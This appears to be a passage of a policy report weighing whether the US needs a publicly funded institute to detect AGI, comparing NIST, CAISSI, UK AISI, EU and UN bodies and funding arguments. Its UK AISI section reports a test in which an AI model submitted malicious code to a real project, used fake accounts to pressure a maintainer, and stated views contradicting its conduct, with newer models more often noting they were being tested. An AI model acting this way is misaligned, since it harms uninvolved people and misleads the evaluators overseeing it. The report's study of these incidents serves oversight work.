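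Four cases are too few to show which of these mattered most. The danger may explain most of the difference, since neither body that Congress closed protected anyone from being killed. If so, an AGI institute's survival will depend largely on whether legislators keep seeing advanced AI as a threat, however good the institute's tests are. It could still improve its chances by reporting its coverage every year and producing evaluations that agencies and companies use in the meantime. Funding from several governments would also help, but it might make American developers more reluctant to share their secrets.

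The table applies four conditions to each case, and then to the SAGI Institute as Castro described it.

| Case | Measurable target | Signal independent of the party watched | Fixed mandate | Political protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's SETI programme | Partly: stars and frequencies to cover, but no measure of how close a discovery was | Yes: radio waves | No law required it | Weak: few contractors, no scientific field behind it, frequent ridicule | Cancelled in 1993 after less than a year of full searching; private donors continued part of it |
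| NASA's asteroid search | Yes: 90 percent of objects at least 140 metres across | Yes: reflected light and heat | Yes: the 2005 law, at first without money | Fairly strong: public support and an organised lobby | 45 percent found by April 2025; the 2020 deadline missed |
| Nuclear-test monitoring | Yes: detect explosions with a planned network of 337 facilities | Yes: shock waves, sound and radioactive material | Yes: a 1947 order, then a treaty that is not yet in force | Strong: many governments share the cost | Found the first Soviet test and all six declared North Korean tests |
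| Office of Technology Assessment | No | No: it depended on experts and published information | Partly: a statute, but disagreement about its purpose | Weak after 1994, despite a board split equally between the parties | Lost its funding in 1995; GAO slowly took over some of the work |
| SAGI Institute (proposed) | Possible, if it sets targets for coverage | No: it would rely on developers and whistleblowers | None so far | None so far | Not created |

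## Do government AI institutes already do this job?

Several governments already test AI models, so Congress might not need a new institute to look for AGI. NIST, the federal standards agency, has the longest record of testing other people's software. It has evaluated commercial face recognition for more than twenty years, and it now houses CAISI, the centre that evaluates frontier models.

### NIST's face-recognition tests

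Since 2017 NIST has run its face-recognition tests continuously, and developers from any country can enter. A developer sends NIST a finished program without the source code. NIST runs the program on its own computers, using photographs the developer has never seen, such as police mugshots and visa pictures. Entry is voluntary, and NIST publishes the results under each developer's name.

The program compares two photographs and gives a score for how alike the faces are. Any score above a chosen threshold counts as a match. If the threshold is too low, the program will match photographs of different people (a false positive), and if it is too high, the program will fail to match photographs of the same person (a false negative). NIST measures both errors because a developer could reduce either one by moving the threshold, which would increase the other.

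For *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 2* (2018), NIST's Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 127 algorithms from 39 developers on a database of 26.6 million photographs. The most accurate algorithm failed to find the right person in about 0.2 percent of searches, compared with 4 percent in 2014. Algorithms from 28 developers beat the best one from late 2013.

The same team's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019) examined whether error rates differed between demographic groups. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. When the algorithms compared pairs of photographs, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Several algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training photographs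 matter. Some of the most accurate face-search algorithms had no measurable gap.

A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference between groups. Suppose a threshold produces one false match in 10,000 comparisons for one group, and the rate for another group is 100 times as high. The second group then gets one false match in 100 comparisons. An overall score for general intelligence can hide a weakness in the same way.

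NIST cannot approve or ban a product, but its tests influence developers. Companies advertise high placings, and government buyers consult the results. A developer can also submit a revised version a few months later to find out whether its changes worked. NIST now publishes error rates by demographic group as part of the continuing tests, which gives developers a reason to reduce the gaps.

The weakness is that developers can decline to take part. Some American police forces had used Amazon's Rekognition service, but the company did not submit it for the 2019 study, saying that a cloud service did not fit the test's format. Most American frontier models are also cloud services, and their developers would be far more reluctant to send NIST a copy.

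Face recognition is also easier to score than general intelligence. NIST knows whether two photographs show the same person, so it can count a program's mistakes without first agreeing on definitions. But an AGI institute could still keep its test material secret, accept entries continuously and publish results by name, as NIST does. NIST has begun to do some of this for AI models. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July on a new programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

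### CAISSI's mandate

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST, which removed "safety" from the title. It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in the autumn of 2026, only because the federal government had adopted a new name for AI.

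Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, tracks how widely people adopt foreign systems, and looks for back doors and other hidden features in adversaries' models.

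The centre's mandate does not mention general intelligence. Its focus on demonstrable risks makes sense for a small office, since a tester can check whether a model writes working attack software. But a model that could do most office work as well as a person would not be a demonstrable risk of this kind. The centre could still measure such a model under its instruction to assess American and foreign capabilities, but it would not have to say how the model compared with people.

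The centre is also industry's main point of contact in government, and it represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". Developers may cooperate more readily with an office that is partly on their side. But if that office had to announce that a company had built an AGI, it might prompt the regulation it is supposed to resist.

Much of its published work is about how to test AI systems. Early in 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide to running benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Other work covers the statistics of evaluations, the monitoring of systems already in use, and models that cheat on tests. An AGI institute would need all of this work, but none of it specifies which results would count as general intelligence.

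### How the centre tested a Chinese model

Most of the centre's recent public evaluations concern Chinese models. In 2025 it judged that several DeepSeek models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It tested a later model, DeepSeek V4, in April 2026. That model was about eight months behind the leading American models on the centre's overall measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

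CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how the centre makes such comparisons. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The centre ran the model on its own cloud servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the installation.

The overall rating draws on 15 benchmarks and 35 models. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to work out both how able students are and how hard each exam question is. The centre gives every model an ability *θ* and every task a difficulty *δ*. The chance that a model solves a task is then

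p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the centre's chart, a difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance, of solving it.

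GLM-5.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it was about six months behind. In cyber skills it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
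|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software (public) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench: attacking a web browser's engine (public) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science (public) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: school competition mathematics (public) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

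The mathematics test now barely distinguishes between the models. On public software problems, GLM-5.2 scored less than six points below GPT-5.5, but on PortBench, which the centre wrote and keeps private, it scored 36 points below. The difficulty of the tasks may explain part of the difference, but developers also cannot train on a test they have never seen. Z.ai had ranked its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but the centre found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

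GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so these results show only how easily a person could misuse it by typing requests.

For the capability tests, the centre used non-public versions of the three American models with some safeguards switched off. The developers presumably supplied them under voluntary agreements. The centre therefore has some of the access an AGI institute would need, at least while the companies remain willing.

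But the rating compares models only with each other, so it can show that one model is six months behind another but not whether either matches a median adult. Because it reduces each model's ability to a single score, it would also hide the mixture of strong mathematics and poor memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found. The centre partly allows for this by fitting a separate scale for cyber skills.

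Both problems look fixable. Psychologists designed item response theory for people, so the centre could give the same tasks to a sample of adults and place their results on the chart beside the models'. With a separate chart for each faculty, it would have something close to the profile that Burnell and colleagues want. The centre would need a larger budget and an instruction to do this work.

### Money, leadership and the White House

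CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That is less than the $12 million a year NASA spent on its search for alien signals in the early 1990s, even before adjusting for inflation. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISSI evaluates, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

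The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Frequent changes of director would be a particular problem for an AGI institute, because it would have to keep its definitions and test conditions steady long enough to compare one year's models with the next year's.

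It has also become unclear who is in charge of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

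On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts probably describe the same arrangement, though one involves a physical move and the other only a reporting line. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither account gives an example of a changed finding.

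### Whether the centre stopped publishing

The same Associated Press story reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". In December, NIST's website listed a new draft open for public comment, and the difference in dates explains much of the contradiction.

On 10 June, Hsiao (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the centre had been told to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models. But on 17 July, NIST (2026) released a summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment. The centre also published a joint test with UK AISI of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) lists the model's weights as due for release by 27 July.

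In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. On 17 September it published an assessment of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In October the centre and two security agencies issued guidance on AI incidents (NSA, 2026). The guidance contains ten voluntary practices, from preparation to reporting, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

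All of this came before the story of 8 November, so the phrase about having stopped publishing research was too broad when it appeared. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the extra ability people gain from using AI, which researchers can measure by comparing people who have a model's help with people who do not.

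The evidence fits a narrower version of the claim, that the centre seems to have stopped publishing separate reports on leading American models while still publishing guidance and assessments of foreign ones. Every assessment of a named model that NIST has listed since June is of a Chinese model, and the GLM-5.2 report includes American models only for comparison. This is consistent with the instruction Hsiao described, though the administration has not explained the pattern.

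This gap is especially serious for a search for AGI because the most capable models are American. The centre has tested several of them, yet the public can read in detail how far a Chinese company has fallen behind, but not how close the American models have come to human ability.

Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 shows why an independent source is useful. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques bypassed the Chinese model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against protected Claude models. The result may well be right, but Anthropic sells a competing product. Readers could trust the finding more if a government laboratory had run the same attacks on both GLM-5.3 and Claude.

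### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's main agreement with American developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and the companies signed on 29 September 2026. Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing" from the companies. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported the creation of the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. According to Daws, the Force is meant to put the Accord into practice with six frontier developers.

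The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (3 December). They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before they know the standards.

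Outside auditors would be better than companies checking themselves. But an auditor of internal controls could confirm that a developer had tested a model on schedule without finding out what the model could do. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors, and the government has no penalty for a company that leaves a voluntary agreement.

The administration has been secretive about its separate framework for testing models before release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office, to which some of CAISSI's officials would report, then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

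An AGI institute inside this structure could brief the president quickly, as a post-detection protocol would require. But it would be poorly placed to inform the public, because the White House has so far treated even the rules for testing as confidential.

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is the closest existing institution to a national body that watches frontier AI. The British government formed it from an earlier task force in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers set it up without an act of Parliament, so it began with no legal power to demand models from developers and has relied on agreements with them. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he intended to make it a legally independent body.

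In 2025 the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which is consistent with the Associated Press's comparison with CAISSI. It can therefore run its own research programme as well as test products. Developers have a reason to cooperate, because its staff can find faults that the company's own testers missed.

Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracked about two years of changes in AI models. In late 2023, leading models completed 9 percent of the cyber tasks the institute rated as apprentice level. By 2025 they completed about 50 percent, and one model had completed tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. Models also finished over 40 percent of software tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5 percent. On tests of skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rose from 5 to 60 percent.

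This is more useful for finding AGI than CAISSI's scale in one respect, because it describes tasks by the experience or time a person would need to do them. It shows that models have moved from trainee level towards expert level. But the institute chose the areas for the dangers they pose, and they do not cover the whole range of human cognitive work, so even an expert score in every area would not establish that a model was generally intelligent.

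Any future institute should study a test that went wrong in July 2026. AISI was examining the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

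The institute then replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so an evaluator who relied on its answers would have misjudged its conduct. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better behaviour during tests rather than in general.

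An AGI institute would face the same danger more acutely. To learn the most that a model can do, it would have to remove the model's restrictions and give it tools. If it found AGI, it would have done this with an extremely capable machine. It would need sealed networks and a tested way to stop a run before it examined any new model.

On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that its designers had hardened, leaving no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models took control of it without human help in every run they completed, and carried out original security research along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

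The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave them extra access at the start. Still, the pace is remarkable, since no model had beaten the institute's small and weakly defended test network until April. The institute considers the new result consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cyber risk rating for both models.

Americans thus learned from a British government office what two American models could do. The result provides a lot of information about one dangerous skill but little about how general the models' abilities are. It also shows that a public body can test the newest models within weeks of their release, name them, and admit a flaw in its own set-up.

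### The European and United Nations panels

The European Union has a legal procedure for raising an alarm about AI models, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the Union, or belongs in the law's category of models with systemic risk.

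The experts need no power over companies themselves, because the Commission can act on their alerts. It can demand documents or access to the model for its own evaluation, and it can require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

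In the law, a "general-purpose" model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The term includes ordinary chatbots and does not mean AGI. The systemic-risk category covers models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. Like CAISSI's scale, this category compares models with other models rather than with people. The Act applies mainly to models on the European market, so it might not cover one that an American developer kept entirely in-house.

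The United Nations panel has a broader membership and much less power. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. The members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, which is meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

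This panel is close to the IPCC-style one that Castro rejected in 2023, and his complaint about slow advice is still partly valid. But its experts come from many countries, so governments that would dismiss an American finding might accept its judgement on which tests are sound. It has no laboratory and no right to examine a model, so it would have to rely on evidence from others.

### How the bodies compare with Castro's plan

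The table rates each body on Castro's four tasks. "Partly" means a body does related work on dangerous or advanced AI, and "no" means it has no comparable task. The ratings are judgements. No body gets a "yes", because none has adopted a definition of AGI.

| Body | Signs of AGI | Tests | Levels | Response to a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | No | Partly: private benchmarks and draft guides, but no human comparison | No: a continuous scale without named levels | Partly: voluntary guidance on incidents |
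| Accord and Super Intelligence Force | No | No: audits of companies' internal controls | No | Partly: coordination between agencies and incident reports from companies |
| UK AISI | Partly: tracks autonomy and self-copying as warning signs | Partly: extensive tests of dangerous skills | Partly: grades cyber tasks from apprentice to expert | No |
| EU scientific panel | Partly: advises on which models pose systemic risk | Partly: helps develop methods of evaluation | Partly: one legal category above other general-purpose models | Partly: an alert can lead to a compulsory investigation |
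| UN scientific panel | Partly: can summarise research on the subject | No | No | No |

UK AISI comes closest to doing the technical work, and the EU panel has the best route from a warning to government action. CAISI benefits from being in the same country as most frontier developers. An international network of government AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in 2024, could help them agree on tests. In a paper listed by NIST, the network sets out key practices and open questions for measuring AI. China is not a member, so the network would not by itself give the United States and China the common understanding that Castro hoped for.

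Neither the bodies in the table nor the Pentagon's steering committee has a mandate to declare that a machine has reached AGI. Any of them could mention AGI in a report, but none is required to examine every candidate, apply a fixed threshold or announce the result. If a generally intelligent model posed a serious risk, the EU panel could issue an alert about the danger, and UK AISI could publish the model's scores on particular skills, but people would still have to decide for themselves whether it was an AGI.

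## Should the public pay for it?

No existing body has a duty to look for AGI, so Congress would have to pay for that work or decide that somebody else should do it. Castro gave no cost estimate for his institute and little argument for public money. Two other writers had made a fuller case two years earlier, and later events allow a partial test of it.

### The case for measuring AI inside government

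In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, urged governments to build a permanent capacity to track what AI can do and how it affects society. Officials already used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they mostly convened experts when a question came up, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow.

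They define measuring as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, for instance about how well a system performs a task, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to track changes. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in September was a measurement. Seeing how far the best score had jumped since July required monitoring, and the jump probably matters more than the score to an institute looking for AGI. A government that monitors several fields can also compare them. If AI for attacking computer systems were improving faster than AI for defending them, the government could put more money into defence.

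Whittlestone and Clark want governments to do the core of this work themselves. Officials who set the questions are more likely to get answers they can use, and the staff who run the measurements can advise other departments. A government that owns its datasets and search tools can also use them to study a new question without depending on a contractor. Universities and companies could still do part of the work under contract.

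Whittlestone and Clark would start with small pilot projects. Their eight suggestions include a survey of AI datasets to find whom they leave out, competitions to measure the progress of industrial robots, and a national record of harm caused by AI. Another pilot would track who controls the talent, data and computing needed to develop AI. None of the eight pilots is a search for general intelligence, though tracking those resources would help an institute decide which developers to examine. The pilots are also meant to prevent what Whittlestone and Clark call a natural failure, in which a measurement body's figures never reach the people making decisions.

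In a footnote to their proposal, Whittlestone and Clark say that governments should not seek "privileged access" to corporate information. Officials would analyse commercially available systems and learn what an ordinary customer could learn. The proposal does allow confidential exchanges with industry about security threats. This restriction mattered less in 2021, when AI researchers published much of their work openly. Developers now use their best models internally before anyone outside sees them. A government that followed the footnote today could confirm an AGI once it went on sale, but would probably miss one that a developer kept for itself.

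### Three predictions, five years later

Whittlestone and Clark predicted three consequences if governments ignored their advice. These predictions can be tested only imperfectly, because Britain and the United States took some of the advice when they set up AI safety institutes in 2023.

Whittlestone and Clark expected companies to exploit the lack of monitoring by deploying AI that harmed other people, while governments lacked the tools to respond. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 442 percent rise in AI-enhanced voice phishing in 2024, but criminals made those calls, and nobody has shown that better measurement would have stopped them. The evidence supports the prediction of harm but doesn't establish the cause they gave for it.

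Second, they predicted that the gap in knowledge between companies and governments would widen until a new product surprised officials and led to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Something close to this happened in 2026. The Trump administration had become worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models, and on 12 June it used export controls to stop the company from giving foreign nationals access to one of them, Fable 5. The Institute for Law & AI describes the decision as the abrupt start of a de facto licensing regime.

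The order covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic saw no way to comply except to shut the model down for everyone. The company restored it some weeks later with tighter safeguards. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. The government had justified the controls with verbal evidence, without a report from expert evaluators.

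Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre at NIST seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that the results had little influence on the decision. More testing alone would therefore not have prevented the episode. The problem was that measurement was disconnected from decisions, which Whittlestone and Clark had warned about, and a new institute could have the same problem.

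The June order was also an executive decision, and Congress has been slow to legislate on AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for relying on measurements that do not exist. The framework attaches testing duties and legal liability to "severe risk" without defining the phrase. CAISI would have to develop the missing methods later, with the companies it would be measuring.

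The third prediction, that private interests would fill the gap by paying for monitoring schemes that served narrow commercial ends, is about half right. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, describes a contest to become the industry's approved outside evaluators and notes that parts of today's evaluation system grew out of efforts to market new models. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told her that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model creates security flaws in software. But METR, the best-known evaluator, says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and it has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic.

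### Why companies would pay too little

A published warning that AGI had arrived would be what economists call a public good. One person could use it without leaving less for others, and nobody could keep it from people who had not paid.

Suppose that a reliable warning would be worth $200,000 a year to each of 1,000 companies and public agencies, and that an institute to provide it costs $100 million a year. The total benefit is $200 million a year, twice the institute's cost, but no single organisation would pay more than $200,000 of that cost, and each would do best if the others paid. Taxation solves this by making everyone contribute. In general, the institute is worth having when *n* × *b* exceeds *C*, where *n* is the number of organisations, *b* is the benefit to each and *C* is the cost.

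The public-goods argument applies only if the institute publishes its findings. A secret finding could be very valuable to the one investor or government that held it, so some buyers will pay for private testing. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients, but those clients have no reason to pay to inform everyone else. The argument shows that companies acting in their own interest would publish too little, but not that the state must pay, because charities also fund public goods.

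NIST's work on faces shows how public measurement can help people who did not pay for it. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study that found commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across skin types and genders, built on a dataset and method that NIST had developed earlier, as Whittlestone and Clark point out. IBM then updated its system to reduce the bias, and NIST could not have charged any of the people who benefited.

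The findings may hurt developers, which gives them another reason to underpay. This conflict of interest also makes their assessments of their own systems suspect, and outsiders will discount even an honest result. Whittlestone and Clark raised a related worry about Europe's AI rules: without government involvement, industry could capture the standards and "mark their own work".

A public institute would also have a conflict of interest. Legislators would probably give it more money if they thought AGI was near, so its managers would have some reason to sound alarmed. Congress could reduce this temptation by judging the institute on how many models it tested and how accurate its tests proved, and by requiring it to set its detection threshold in advance.

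### The record of forecasts

Castro's premise that AGI may be a "perpetual mirage" was based on early AI researchers having been too optimistic. Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results.

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

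| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
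| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | OpenAI announced a proof on one of the Millennium problems, the Navier-Stokes equations, in September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most, but gave only a 7 percent chance of the last result by the end of 2027. He attributes part of his error to arithmetic. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to double from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20. A forecaster who expects a gain of two points each time will therefore underestimate the score by more and more.

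The most aggressive forecasters did overshoot. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario of extremely rapid progress, an estimate they later revised to 75 percent. Todd estimates 70 to 90 percent. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Much of the surprise has been on benchmarks, and a model can do very well on those while changing the economy little.

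The record makes "perpetual" hard to defend, though it does not show that AGI has arrived. In 2023 Castro wrote that current models were not the ones causing fears about human survival. Within three years the government had forced a commercial model off the market over its hacking skills. A patient search modelled on SETI now looks like the wrong plan, and delay is now a bigger worry than boredom. The Federation of American Scientists expects an enlarged federal testing centre to need at least 18 months to reach full capacity. If Congress funded it in early 2027, the centre would be fully ready in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. Shane Legg thinks "Minimal AGI" is more likely than not to arrive before then.

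Bad forecasts also strengthen the argument for measurement. Experts were wrong by decades about AI's progress in mathematics, so officials need to know what models can do now. If experts could reliably predict when AGI would arrive, a small panel could advise Congress at almost no cost.

### Could private testers do it?

One argument against public funding is that an institute would spend tax money copying work that nonprofits already do well. Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation publish measurements that anyone can use. Amodei's plan includes resident evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and he names METR as a candidate for the role. The White House would like the industry to find ways of policing itself.

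METR's access has grown since its eleven-week study of Anthropic. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR accepts free use of developers' models, which has a cash value even if METR never sells it. Anthropic could also withdraw that access, whereas a bank cannot expel its regulator. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

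The article is polemical and partly guesswork. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but concedes that nobody can prove the charity intended the money for METR. METR also told readers that Anthropic had removed much of its best evidence, which counts in METR's favour. The point about revocable access is much stronger, because it would hold even if every METR employee were beyond suspicion.

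A public institute's staff would still have social ties to AI developers. Few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and most of them have worked for a developer or alongside people who do. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the federal testing centre, and by September 2026 he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Congress could, however, require public employees to sell shares, stay out of cases involving former colleagues and wait before taking a job in the industry, whereas it has no such direct control over a charity's staff.

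Private measurement can also stop when the sponsor loses interest. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran an annual contest that produced useful evidence of how well warehouse robots could pick and stow goods. Whittlestone and Clark believe Amazon ended it because the company was disappointed with the progress. Governments end programmes too, as happened with NASA's SETI programme, but when a programme is set up by statute, the decision to end it is at least public.

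The hybrid that Whittlestone and Clark recommended is probably the sensible arrangement. A public institute could pay nonprofits to build tests and use their results as a second opinion, while keeping the records and making the final judgement itself. That would cost less than duplicating their work and give the government a check on its own evaluators.

### Politics, capture and regulation

Free-market critics object most strongly to giving officials power over AI. R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* quotes Adam Thierer, who wrote that "America did not have a Federal Internet Agency" and sees no need for a "Department of AI" now. Londoño expects an agency that approves models to suffer from regulatory capture and politicisation, and to punish companies the administration dislikes. Thierer saw signs of this in the Fable affair. In R Street's *Trump promised to bring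 order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he says the administration's priorities seem to have shifted to "taking down Anthropic".

These criticisms apply to a power to block models, which Castro's institute would not have. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), Londoño accepts that there is a good case for evaluation, whose purpose he describes as providing a "second voice" to tell the public whether a developer's safety claims are sound. He objects to the White House keeping the criteria and results secret, and wants Congress to write the rules. The James Madison Institute, another free-market think tank, warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for a later administration, but it still wants CAISI to keep testing models before release.

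Published evaluations might even restrain a hostile administration. In June the government acted without a technical report, so Anthropic had nothing specific to rebut. If the law had required named experts to publish a finding based on criteria set in advance, the company could have challenged the evidence. An institute would still be vulnerable if the president could replace its director at will. A fixed term would help, though the Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding despite its balanced board.

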